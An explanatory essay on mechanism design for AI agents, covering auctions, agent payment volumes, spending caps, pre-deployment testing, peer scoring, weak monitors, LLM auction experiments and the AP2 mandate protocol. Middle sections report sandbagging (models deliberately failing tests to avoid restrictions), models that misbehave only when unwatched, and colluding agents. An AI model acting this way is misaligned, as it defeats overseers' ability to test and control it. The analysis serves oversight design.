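# Designing mechanisms for AI agents: constraining behaviour, sharing the gains, and who should take part

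## What a mechanism is and why AI agents need one

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for participants who know things the rule-writer does not. Auctions, voting systems, tax schedules and the procedures that match junior doctors to hospitals are all mechanisms. The designer starts with the result she wants and works back to rules that will lead self-interested participants to produce it. For this reason, *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) describes the field as game theory in reverse. Leonid Hurwicz started the field in the early 1970s with people and firms in mind, but some of the participants are now software.

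An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions, such as purchases or code changes, with little step-by-step human direction. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The agent would have to form its own plan and make deals with strangers to carry it out. The person or organisation for whom an agent acts is its *principal*. An agent can also be a principal. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the term to a supervising agent that hands out subtasks to other agents and combines their answers.

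Delegation creates *private information*, which a participant has and the designer does not. When the hidden information is a fact, such as the condition of a used car or the top price a buyer's agent may pay, economists call the resulting problem adverse selection. When it is an action, such as how hard a worker tried, they call the problem moral hazard. Rauba and colleagues illustrate moral hazard with a gold mine. The employer sees whether the worker finds $2,000 of gold or only $500, but not whether he worked hard. Hard work raises the chance of the big find from one third to two thirds, but to him the effort is equivalent to losing $10. On a flat wage he shirks, and the employer expects $1,000. If she promises him $100 only for the big find, hard work raises his expected pay by about $33, so it is worth the effort even though she still cannot watch him. Her expected profit rises to about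 $1,433 after the bonus.

People who haggle usually share a legal system and have reputations to lose. Two agents from different vendors may have neither in common, and as Ghoroghi points out, making each of them safe in isolation leaves open what happens when they meet. (It also matters that nobody can yet be sure what a trained model is optimising, as Hadfield and Koh stress, since incentives work only on an agent that cares about the payoff.)

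### A decision rule and a transfer rule

A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns what participants report or do into outcomes and payments. Rauba and colleagues write it as a pair (x, m). The decision rule x takes everyone's reports and selects an outcome, for instance who gets an item. The transfer rule m takes the same reports and fixes a payment for each participant, positive if she receives money and negative if she pays it. Write θᵢ for the private information of participant i, and uᵢ for what the outcome is worth to her. Her payoff is then

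payoffᵢ = uᵢ(x, θᵢ) + mᵢ

and the designer, who cannot see θᵢ, has only x and m to work with.

Three agents, A, B and C, want the same hour on a computing cluster. The hour is worth $10 to A's principal, $7 to B's and $4 to C's. Each agent submits one sealed bid. In a *second-price auction*, x gives the hour to the highest bidder, and m charges that bidder the second-highest bid and everyone else nothing. If all three agents bid what the hour is worth to their principals, A wins and pays $7, so its principal gains $3.

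A cannot do better with another bid. Any bid above $7 wins at the same price, because the winner pays the other bidder's bid. Bidding $8 therefore saves A nothing, and bidding $6 gives the slot to B and loses A the $3 gain. B is more tempted to overbid. B could win by bidding $11, but would then pay $10 for a slot worth $7 to B.

In this auction, no bid does better than an honest one, whatever the agents' values and bids. If the slot is worth more to an agent than the highest rival bid, p, the agent gains by winning at p, and an honest bid wins. If the slot is worth less than p, the agent is better off losing, and an honest bid loses. In an auction where the winner pays its own bid, however, A gains nothing by bidding $10. It should bid a little over $7, which requires guessing B's bid, and if A guesses too low (say $6.50), the slot goes to an agent that values it less.

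A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if each participant does best by reporting truthfully and following the rules. The second-price auction meets the stricter standard of being *strategy-proof*, which means that honesty is best whatever the others do, even if they lie. It is *individually rational* because no participant ends up worse off than if they had stayed out. It is *budget-balanced* because the payments add up to zero without an outside subsidy, as long as we count the cluster's owner, who receives A's $7. It is *efficient* because the slot goes to whoever values it most.

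But the guarantee covers only one agent acting alone. If A's operator pays B's operator to stay silent, the price drops to $4 and the two operators have $3 to share. An owner who can see the bids can add a false one at $9.90 and collect that instead of $7. Collusion doesn't require an agreement, either. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level in a repeated price-setting game.

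### Two agents haggling over one item

The auction achieved all of this partly because nobody asked the owner anything. Now suppose she has a private reason to keep the slot, and her agent is dealing with the agent of a single buyer. Each side knows how much it values the slot but can only guess how much the other does.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this small change spoils the result. Their theorem assumes that the seller's cost and the buyer's value are private, independent of each other, and can each fall anywhere within a continuous range. The two ranges must overlap, so that it is uncertain beforehand whether a trade is worth making. Both sides must also be risk-neutral and simply add money to value. Under these conditions, no mechanism can be incentive compatible, individually rational, budget-balanced and efficient at once, where efficient means that the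 item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. This holds even if individual rationality means only that neither side *expects* to lose by taking part.

More patient haggling does not help, because any procedure, however many rounds it has, is equivalent to one in which both sides report their figures truthfully (economists call this the revelation principle). A proof about truthful reporting therefore covers every procedure. Intuitively, an efficient rule has to leave the buyer enough profit to stop her understating her value and the seller enough to stop him overstating his cost, and those two profits add up to more than the trade creates.

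Suppose the cost and the value are each equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $100. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain per meeting would be $16.67.

One rule that achieves this charges the buyer the seller's reported cost and pays the seller the buyer's reported value. Both sides report honestly, for the same reason as in the second-price auction. But when a buyer with a value of $60 meets a seller with a cost of $40, the buyer pays $40, the seller receives $60, and an outsider has to supply the other $20. The subsidy averages $16.67 per meeting, which equals the average gain from trade, and no efficient rule with voluntary participation needs a smaller average subsidy.

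A fixed price of $50 needs no subsidy and gives nobody a reason to lie. But it prevents a buyer at $45 from trading with a seller at $20, and the average gain falls to $12.50. Splitting the difference between the two sides' offers does somewhat better. The buyer understates the value and the seller overstates the cost, and in the standard equilibrium they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25, for an average gain of $14.06. No voluntary rule can do better without a subsidy in this example, and the pair at $60 and $40 still doesn't trade. A designer who could compel both sides to take part could achieve the full $16.67 without a subsidy, but some principals would then expect to lose by it.

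So a designer has to decide, in Ghoroghi's words, "which property to relax, and at what price". His case is energy renovation, where a building's owners and occupants bargain over who pays for the work, and he treats public subsidy as part of the mechanism.

The problem can be avoided when its conditions do not hold. If the seller's cost never exceeds $40 and the buyer's value is never below $60, a fixed price of $50 meets every requirement. AI agents may also have an option that people lack. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents that condition their play on each other's source code, which can sustain cooperation in games where it would otherwise collapse. It is less clear whether this would help with haggling. Inspecting an agent's code reveals only the instructions its principal chose to write, and a buyer who would pay $60 has good reason to write $45 if she expects an inspection.

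### How much agents trade in 2026

AI agents don't seem to buy much, although the headline figures look enormous. Most of those figures come from x402, a payment protocol. The crypto exchange Coinbase contributed it to a new industry foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in July with 40 members. A program requests something from a website, the server returns a price, and the program signs a payment in a dollar-linked digital coin. An intermediary called a facilitator then records the payment on a blockchain and covers the fee.

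Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million x402 payments worth $44.1 million on Base, the protocol's busiest blockchain, between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. They then traced which wallets had funded which. In 21% of the payments, money went from a wallet to itself or round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets. The remaining 15% may have reached an independent seller. By value, independent trade was between $0.19 million, the amount that demonstrably reached a service in the protocol's catalogue, and $20.3 million, the amount they could not show to be manufactured. The upper bound is about 100 times the lower, so the true value remains very uncertain.

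Hodge (2026), writing for the analytics company TRM Labs in *Who's Actually Paying?*, reached a similar view by a different method. He started with 198.9 million payments, worth $52.7 million, made across three blockchains since May 2025. He removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Of that, 0.6% to 7.5%, or roughly $0.15 million to $1.9 million over sixteen months, appeared to come from agents rather than ordinary scripts. He counted any address that always pays the same price as a script, which he concedes may leave out single-purpose agents.

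Newer counts do not show a sharp rise in the value of payments. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, found 11.64 million payments on Base over 30 days, in data they collected on 3 August. These were worth $639,049 in total, or about five cents each. The daily value was about a seventh of the average in Ling and colleagues' period, though the comparison is rough because the two teams used different lists of facilitators. In the autumn, wallet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* reported a count of over 138 million payments on Base by the analytics firm Chainalysis and attributed them all to AI agents, an attribution that the wallet tracing undermines. The same article does report a change that suggests real development, as the median time between a wallet's first funding and its first x402 payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes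 in the third quarter of 2026. One would expect this if developers now set up wallets to make such payments.

The payment mechanism's rules made the count easy to inflate, because facilitators cover the fees and the blockchain doesn't record who controls a wallet. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $355,583 in fees, which the facilitators would pay. Anyone who rewards activity under such rules will attract payments made only to collect the reward.

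Consumer shopping has also gone slowly. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let users tap "Buy" and confirm an order inside ChatGPT, with the merchant paying a small fee. Walmart offered about 200,000 products through it from November. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that shoppers completed purchases there about a third as often as when they clicked through to Walmart's own site. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI conceded in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version had lacked flexibility, and it left checkout to merchants while it concentrated on helping users find products.

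OpenAI returned to purchases in November. Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026), citing Reuters, describes a wallet for a limited group of paying subscribers in the United States. An agent finds the goods and fills in the order, but the user approves every purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance, within limits on amount, category and time. Such an approval would amount to a *mandate*, a signed, machine-readable statement of what an agent may do for its principal. Demand is uncertain. Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up* notes that DoorDash and Uber report relatively few orders from agents. It also notes that Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping agent from its site.

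Because there is so little genuine trade by AI agents to observe, most evidence about mechanisms for them has to come from theory, experiments and older markets.

### Constraint, division and authorship

Anyone who writes rules for agents faces three questions: how the rules can keep agents from doing harm, how they should divide what the agents produce, and who gets to write them. These questions are best considered together, because an answer to one tends to affect the others. The computing-slot auction is a small example of how this happens.

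To discourage misuse of the cluster, the owner might add a constraint, requiring a $20 deposit from every bidder that is refunded if the agent behaves. A's principal is a small firm that can't spare $20, so A drops out. B now wins and pays C's bid of $4. The deposit may well prevent some misuse, but it also leaves B's principal $3 better off and the owner $3 worse off, and the slot goes to a use worth $7 instead of $10.

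A rule for sharing the money that looks fair can remove the reason to bid honestly. Suppose the three principals own the cluster jointly and split the auction's proceeds equally. If everyone bids honestly, A pays $7 and each principal gets $2.33 back. But B, who will lose anyway, can bid $9.90, which raises the price A pays and gives B $3.30 instead.

Who designs the mechanism matters because the designer chooses which property to give up. An owner who writes the rules will want a minimum price. At a minimum of $9 she earns $9 from A instead of $7, but at $11 the cluster goes unused. A public body that wanted the cluster in use would set no minimum. In the haggling example, the theorem means that the designer must choose among a subsidy paid by taxpayers, lost trades that hurt buyers and sellers, and forcing people to take part who would rather stay away.

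## Whether incentives can govern an AI agent

A $100 bonus motivated the gold-mine worker because he wanted $100, but its effect on an AI agent is less obvious. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) argues that the usual remedies for unreliable agents, which are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, might not work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

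Incentives may also fail for simpler reasons. An agent may not care about money, and many of its failures are plain mistakes. An agent that misreads a decimal point and orders 1,000 chairs instead of 100 has no motive for a penalty to outweigh.

How strongly these doubts apply depends on what the incentive acts on. During training, developers score a model's behaviour, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They call the score a *reward*, though nobody receives anything. Reward works whether or not the model wants anything, and it can improve the model's skill as well as its motives. After deployment, the model usually stops learning, and the designer instead controls its permissions, such as which tools it can use and how much it can spend. A $500 limit prevents further spending whether the agent is greedy or confused.

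Financial incentives influence the agent's principal or deployer. A fine does not directly affect software unless its training or instructions make it avoid fines, but it gives the company running the software a reason to choose a better agent or monitor it more closely. The doubts about incentives therefore apply mainly to paying or fining the agent itself. The designer can still use reward and permissions to govern the agent, but has to set them without knowing the model's objectives or capabilities.

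### Hidden goals and hidden abilities

Some of this ignorance comes with delegation. In the supervised teams of agents that Rauba and colleagues describe, each sub-agent reads material that never enters the supervisor's context window (the limited text a language model can take into account at once). Its behaviour depends on numerical parameters that nobody can yet interpret as reasons, and its explanation may leave out the reasoning that produced its answer. This ignorance does harm mainly when the sub-agents don't share the supervisor's goals, because the system then does something other than what the principal intended. Economists call this difference *agency loss*.

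Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, treat this as a problem of writing rules for an agent whose goals and abilities are both private information. They describe the agent by its *type*:

t = (A, u, h, π)

Here A is the set of actions the agent can carry out, u is its preferences, h is its beliefs about the state of the world, and π is the information it will receive before it acts. The theory requires only that the agent's choices be consistent enough for an observer to describe them as if the agent were maximising something, so "preferences" need not mean inner wants. Selection can also produce behaviour that looks strategic in agents that have no strategy. If developers retrain the models they catch misbehaving and keep the rest, they end up favouring models that misbehave only when nobody is watching.

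An AI agent can hide an ability it has but can't fake one it lacks. An agent that can break into a server can deliberately fail a hacking test, which researchers call *sandbagging*, but one that can't break in has no way to pass. Agents can fake preferences, however, because a badly behaved agent can claim to have whatever values the designer wants.

The revelation principle, which simplified the haggling problem, still holds after this change. A designer might use test suites, interviews, probation periods or requests for approval, and Bergemann and colleagues count all of these as reports by the agent. The designer can get the same result as any such procedure by asking the agent for its type and recommending a course of action, under rules that make it best for the agent to answer honestly and follow the recommendation. In the proof, the designer works out what each type would have done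 in the original procedure and does it on the agent's behalf. Asking directly gives the agent no new ways to lie, because an able agent could already have imitated a weaker one in the original procedure.

A designer must secure honesty and obedience together. Suppose she forbids foreign transfers only to agents that have shown they can make them. An agent with that ability could deliberately fail the test, receive the laxer rules meant for a weaker agent, and then send money abroad. She would miss this if she checked only that an honest agent obeys and that a lying agent gains nothing as long as it follows its instructions. The remedy here is to forbid the transfers to all agents, including those that seem unable to make them.

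A designer cannot secure every behaviour by charging an agent for its actions. Suppose a coding agent should patch minor bugs and rewrite the program for serious ones. Only the agent sees how serious a bug is, so the designer can charge for rewrites but cannot vary the charge with the bug. If a patch is always worth 0 to the agent, and a rewrite is worth 5 when the bug is serious and 4 when it is minor, a charge of 4.5 produces the right behaviour. But if a rewrite is worth 6 when the bug is minor and still 5 when it is serious, no charge works, because preventing needless rewrites takes a charge of at least 6, which also prevents the necessary ones.

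The general condition is that the agent must not gain in total if we shuffle the assigned actions among the situations it might see. For every cycle of signals s₁, s₂, …, returning to s₁,

Σₖ [U(aₖ, sₖ) − U(aₖ₊₁, sₖ)] ≥ 0

where aₖ is the action the designer assigns after signal sₖ, and U(a, s) is what the agent expects from action a after seeing s. For the coding agent, the sum is (0 − 4) + (5 − 0) = 1 in the workable case and (0 − 6) + (5 − 0) = −1 in the other.

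Honest reporting requires a condition of the same form, with types in place of signals:

Σₖ [G(tₖ, tₖ) − G(tₖ, tₖ₊₁)] ≥ 0

G(t, r) is the payoff an agent of type t expects if it reports type r and then takes the actions that suit it best under the rewards attached to that report, excluding any flat bonus for the report itself. G therefore covers agents that lie and then disobey. The designer needs rewards that satisfy both conditions, which is why Bergemann and colleagues use the term *nested cyclical monotonicity*.

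The second condition applies only to cycles in which each type can pass for the next. A weak agent cannot pass for a strong one, so no such cycle links agents of different ability. A designer with unlimited rewards can therefore always make a strong agent reveal its strength by attaching a large enough bonus to the harder test. Agents with equal ability but different preferences can pass for each other, so the condition can fail for them.

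### A spending cap, worked through

A designer who can only set permissions cannot offer the agent a bonus. Suppose an agent buys computing capacity, and the right amount to spend, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, in thousands of dollars. Only the agent learns θ, and it does so before it buys. If the agent spends a, the designer loses (a − θ)². The agent prefers to spend θ + 0.2, which is $200 too much.

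If the agent is unrestricted, the designer loses 0.2² = 0.040 every time. Using the agent is still better than fixing the amount in advance, in which case the designer would choose 0.5 and lose 0.083 on average.

Now she sets a cap, c. The agent spends θ + 0.2 as long as that is below c, and spends c otherwise. Her expected loss is

L(c) = 0.2² × (c − 0.2) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with θ running from c − 0.2 to 1

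and its slope is L′(c) = 0.2² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 0.8. At that cap the agent overspends by the full 0.2 whenever θ is below 0.6, and this contributes 0.024 to the expected loss. When θ is higher it spends 0.8, which is too much if θ is under 0.8 and too little if θ is over it. These cases add about 0.005. The total is 0.029, or 27% less than without a cap. In dollars, the typical (root-mean-square) error falls from $200 to about $171.

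This is a standard result about delegation that long predates AI agents. Bergemann and colleagues extend it to a bias that the designer doesn't know. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the best cap is 1 − √(0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.776, where 0.2 is the average bias and 0.1 is its standard deviation. Uncertainty about the agent's goals therefore tightens the cap, as bias does. Letting agents choose from a menu of limits doesn't help if the agents are all equally able, because the more biased ones would pick the looser limits.

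A charge would do better than a cap if it worked. A charge of 0.4 per unit spent lowers the agent's preferred purchase from θ + 0.2 to θ, which eliminates the loss. But the charge has to match the bias (an agent with a bias of 0.3 would still overspend by 0.1), and it affects only an agent that weighs charges against its other aims. A cap requires no cooperation from the agent, only payment software that can refuse purchases above the limit.

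### When a test before deployment helps

AI developers already make deployment depend on test results. Bergemann and colleagues quote the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which call for stronger safeguards as models become more capable. A strategic agent will notice which test scores lead to looser rules.

In one example, a weak agent and a strong agent are equally common. The weak agent can spend at most 0.8 and has a bias of 0.3, while the strong agent can spend up to 1 and has a bias of 0.1. The designer would like to cap the weak agent at 0.7 and the strong agent at 0.9, and a test lets her do so. The strong agent passes because passing gets it the looser cap, which the weak agent would also like but can't pass the test to get. Using the test reduces the average loss by only about 6%, from 0.0332 with a single cap of 0.776 to 0.0313.

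With the biases reversed, she would like to cap the strong agent at 0.7 and leave the weak one at its natural limit of 0.8. But the strong agent can fail the test on purpose and spend 0.8, so her best option is to cap both at 0.776, which needs no test.

Bergemann and colleagues prove the general version of this result. Because an able agent can always pretend to be less able, the cap cannot fall as demonstrated ability rises. If bias falls with ability across the whole range, testing works as well as knowing every agent's type, but if bias rises with ability across the whole range, testing does not help. If agents of middling ability are the most biased, the designer sets the same cap for a range of agents and loosens it only for those that prove exceptionally able.

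The futility result assumes that a strong agent can hide its ability without being caught, that the designer cannot offer a bonus for showing it, and that the agent anticipates the consequences of its score. The last assumption is no longer far-fetched. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or removal of the ability. The safety policies tighten as ability rises, which rewards an agent for failing a test.

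An agent that reveals a dangerous ability in return for looser limits also relies on the designer not to tighten them afterwards. The theory assumes that the designer keeps her commitments, but a developer who has just discovered a dangerous ability would find this one hard to keep, and arguably shouldn't keep it.

### Agents that check other agents

A designer who employs several agents can use each to learn about the others. Suppose two agents review a software release that is equally likely to be sound or faulty. If it is sound, both see clean results. If it is faulty, one agent, chosen at random, sees the fault and the other sees a clean result. Both agents prefer to release the software even if it is faulty, and the designer cannot check the result herself.

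*Peer scoring* rewards each agent according to how well its report predicts the other agent's report. An agent that reports "fault" gets 1 point if the other reports "clean" and loses 1 point if the other also reports a fault. An agent that reports "clean" gets 7/9 of a point if the other agrees and 1/9 if it doesn't. Suppose each agent expects the other to be honest. An agent that saw the fault knows that the other saw nothing wrong, so it expects 1 point for reporting the fault and 7/9 for hiding it. An agent that saw a clean result believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other did too, so it expects 5/9 for reporting "clean" and 1/3 for inventing a fault. In both cases, the agent expects 2/9 of a point more for telling the truth. A further adjustment cancels the agents' preference for releasing, and the designer forbids any action that doesn't fit the reports.

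Bergemann and colleagues prove that large enough scores of this kind can secure any behaviour the agents are capable of. The result requires that agents of different types hold different beliefs about one another, and that the designer know what each type believes. Rewards must also be free and unbounded, which is plausible for a number in a training run but not for dollars. The scheme doesn't rule out other equilibria. In the software example, one agent can always report a fault while the other always reports a clean result, and neither gains by changing, so the designer never releases anything. Two agents that could collude would both report "clean" every time and average 7/9 of a point, compared with 2/3 for reporting honestly.

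Some evidence suggests that the basic idea works on language models. Bergemann and colleagues describe an experiment in which Qiu, Carroll and Allen used peer scores to retrain models, recovering most of the accuracy the models had lost through deceptive training.

*Coupled rewards* make each agent's reward depend on the other's action. In the earlier example of buying computing capacity, suppose there are now two agents, one biased 0.2 too high and the other 0.2 too low. The designer knows that the biases are equal and opposite, but not how large they are or which agent has which. She charges each agent 4.5 times the squared gap between their purchases. This moves the purchases towards each other, to θ + 0.02 and θ − 0.02. A higher charge would bring them closer still.

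More elaborate charges work for other pairs of biases, as long as one bias falls as the other rises and the designer knows the curve relating them. But if both agents lean 0.2 too high, they agree from the start, so the charge is zero and both overspend as before. Two copies of the same model would probably have this problem.

Developers also use a weaker, more trusted model to watch a stronger one. Suppose that the monitor can tell how biased the strong agent is but cannot do its work, and that the monitor itself leans 0.1 too high. The designer can let it approve or reject the strong agent, with a fixed purchase of 0.5 after a rejection. She can instead let it set the agent's spending limits or its rewards. The formulas of Bergemann and colleagues give these losses for the designer:

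| What the monitor controls | Loss if the strong agent is unbiased | Loss if its bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or rejection | 0 | 0.090 |
| Spending limits | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor with more control corrects the strong agent more exactly, but towards the monitor's own preference. If fewer than about 9% of strong agents have the bias, approval is best. Between about 9% and 12%, the designer should let the monitor set spending limits, and above about 12%, the designer should let it set rewards.

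Bergemann and colleagues also construct a menu of rewards that removes the monitor's influence if the designer knows an upper limit on the monitor's bias. If the monitor understates the strong agent's bias, the rewards lead that agent to buy an extreme amount (for example, 1.8 when the right amount is never above 1). The monitor dislikes this too, so it reports accurately and the designer's loss falls to zero.

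But the scheme punishes a monitor's honest mistakes as well as its deceit, so it can be a poor choice when the monitor is inaccurate. If the monitor estimates a bias of 0.3 as 0.25, the strong agent spends 1.8 whenever the right amount is above 0.95, and the expected loss is about 0.036. If the monitor could set rewards freely, the same mistake would lead to a loss of 0.0225.

### How language models respond in experiments

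The theory assumes that agents recognise what is in their interest. The second-price auction tests this well, because bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others do. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran such auctions with three language-model bidders, each with a private value between $0 and $49. They compared sealed bids with a rising price, where the agent decides at each step whether to stay in. Both formats use the same rules for who wins and what they pay. The table shows the average gap between a model's bid and its private value.

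| Model | Sealed bid | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

All four models bid too low, whereas people in similar experiments tend to bid too high. The models wrote a short plan before each bid, and the most common plan was to bid just under value to keep a profit margin. Bidding under value makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but in this auction they don't.

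Explanations helped. When Zhu and colleagues added a reminder that the bid decides whether you win and not what you pay, the average size of the error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Setting out what happens after a win and after a loss reduced it to $1.29. Asking the models to think about their opponents made them worse by $0.76. (With only four models these effects are suggestive, and none is statistically significant in the strictest check, which treats each model as a single observation.)

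These errors support the point about competence, since the incentive was flawless and the models failed to identify it. But these models date from 2024 and early 2025. Zhu and colleagues also tested more capable models. A separate model graded the written plans and found that 45% of those from the more capable models explained why honest bidding is safe, compared with 2.7% of those from the original four. The researchers note that models already close to honest bidding have little to gain from such help.

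The choice of model can matter as much as the rules. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports 30 trials with each of two models under the same mechanism. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value of 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. The outcome was efficient in all 60 trials, so outcomes can be efficient even when bids aren't truthful. A first run understated how truthful Scout's bids were because the software extracted the wrong number from its answers. Bids can also depend on what information bidders receive. In *InfoBid* (2025), language-model bidders with full information bid exactly what they estimated the item was worth, but some other disclosure rules led to deviations.

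Whether agents change their behaviour when the payoffs change is a separate question. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games where each player gains by defecting at the other's expense. In its prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. All the models defected when they played such games once with no mechanism in place.

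The researchers then offered ways to achieve cooperation, including a *mediator* to which a player can delegate its decision. Suppose the mediator cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate, but defects on behalf of the one who delegates if only one does. If one player delegates, the other gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for itself. A contract can achieve the same result with payments between the players. If a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2, the defector is left with 1, and cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other player does.

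Tewolde and colleagues found that contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation among capable models. Repeated play helped much less when partners kept changing. Cooperation under the mechanisms increased further when the researchers simulated a population that shifted towards the models that earned most, which suggests that cooperation didn't depend on the models being kind. The models usually justified their choices, at least in part, by their own payoffs.

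This is fairly good evidence that language models can respond to incentives as the theory predicts. The main limitation is that the payoffs were numbers in a prompt and the researchers told the models to pursue them. A deployed agent has instructions from its principal, habits from training and perhaps the threat of a fine that somebody else will pay. The experiments don't show how it would weigh these.

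Aiming the incentive at the principals, the people who choose the agents, avoids that uncertainty. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat this choice as a game in which each side picks the model that bargains best for it given the other side's pick. They used average results from earlier bargaining between 13 language models to calculate which pair two self-interested principals would deploy. They estimated that a platform offering only Google's Gemini models, minus one outdated version, would raise the two sides' combined payoff by about 11%. Vouchers that each side receives only if both follow the platform's recommendation would raise it by about 30%, at a cost of roughly a tenth of the original payoff. Neither remedy was tested on real principals.

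However, the restriction can fail if the platform leaves the outdated Gemini 1.5 Flash in its catalogue. A second equilibrium then appears in which both sides deploy that model, and together they do worse than with no restriction.

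## Permissions, identities and spending limits

The spending cap in the last section works only if payment software blocks purchases above it. Ordinary card payments are badly suited to this because they are set up for a person pressing "buy" on the seller's website. When an agent presses the button, neither the seller nor the bank can tell what its principal allowed.

### One purchase from start to finish

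In September 2025, Google announced a set of rules for such purchases, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). The rules are built around mandates, and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how an agent can use them to buy something while its principal is away. The worked example in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* is a limited-edition gold sneaker that costs $199. The buyer approves that one shoe and one named seller, and her approval expires an hour later. Suppose she also sets a limit of $200. The purchase then goes as follows:

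1. The buyer tells her agent what she wants, and the agent drafts two mandates. The *checkout mandate* lists the acceptable items and sellers. The *payment mandate* sets the budget and the permitted means of payment. Both are "open", which means that they contain conditions and leave the exact purchase to the agent.
2. Ordinary software with no language model in it shows her the drafts. She approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the software signs them. Each mandate contains the agent's public key, a number that lets anyone check the agent's signature but doesn't help them forge it.
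3. She leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the seller replies with a signed offer of the shoe for $199.
4. The agent writes a "closed" version of each mandate for this one purchase and signs both. A *hash* of the offer, a short code that changes if anyone alters the offer, links the two.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that looks after the buyer's card details. This company checks the signatures and the $200 limit, sometimes together with the card network, and releases a token that can pay for this purchase.
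6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the seller. The seller checks the agent's signature against the key the buyer approved, and checks the offer against her list. The seller's payment processor confirms that the token matches the offer and takes the money.
7. The seller and the processor each return a signed receipt.

AP2's designers assume that the agent may be an attacker, so *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires every check to run in conventional code that gives the same answer each time, even if a seller uses a language model for the conversation. An agent that misreads a price can still sign a closed mandate for $900, but the credential provider will refuse it.

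Even the item check can reject a valid order. Suppose the buyer asks for one pair in red or blue and a second pair in red, and the cart contains a red pair and a blue pair. If the software matches the red pair to the first request, it has nothing left for the second and rejects the order. AP2 suggests an algorithm that searches for any way of matching items to requests that uses every item exactly once.

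Having two mandates also helps the buyer bargain. The seller needs to see the list of items, but the budget is in the payment mandate, which goes to the companies that handle the payment. A seller who knew that the buyer would pay $200 would have less reason to offer the shoe for $180. Separating the mandates may protect the buyer less if the seller processes its own payments, as AP2 allows.

An agent could also spend more than the buyer intended by using a mandate twice. AP2 forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. But this rule relies on the agent, which AP2 is otherwise designed not to trust. If the buyer had approved two sellers, an agent that broke the rule could order a $199 pair from each, and each order would look valid to its seller. The credential provider handles both payments, so it is better placed to notice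 and refuse the second.

The credential provider is also the natural place to revoke a mandate, since the agent can't pay without a token. If the buyer forgets to revoke it, the expiry time limits the damage, and AP2 recommends the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish the task.

The mandates and receipts are evidence if the buyer later disputes the purchase. Anyone who has them can recompute the hashes and confirm that the records belong together. But AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep these records, how they should resolve the dispute, or who bears the loss. It also doesn't cover one shopping agent passing its mandate to another, so a supervising agent that hands out subtasks needs some further arrangement.

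### The state of these systems in December 2026

Much of this is still under development. AP2 began to support purchases with the buyer absent only in version 0.2, whose number marks it as a pre-release, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. In April, Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a shared record of what users have approved, which it had developed with Google. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will turn both into payment standards.

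Sellers don't have to use AP2. It is meant to work with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), whose August 2026 version makes mandates an optional extension that is active only if both the seller and the shopping platform support it. The card issuer can still enforce a $200 cap at every shop, but a list of approved items protects the buyer only where someone checks the cart against it.

The card networks also launched their own schemes in 2025. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, approved agents sign their requests to a shop's website so the shop can tell them from unknown bots. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives a registered agent a token to use in place of the card number. Both schemes help identify the agent, but a genuine agent can still make a bad purchase.

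On its own, a payment made through the x402 protocol shows that whoever controls a wallet agreed to a price, but it doesn't identify that person or show what the agent was allowed to buy. The simplest way to limit spending is to keep only a small amount in the wallet, such as $20. AP2's developers have published sample code that combines AP2 with x402, using AP2 mandates to record the agent's permission and x402 to move the money.

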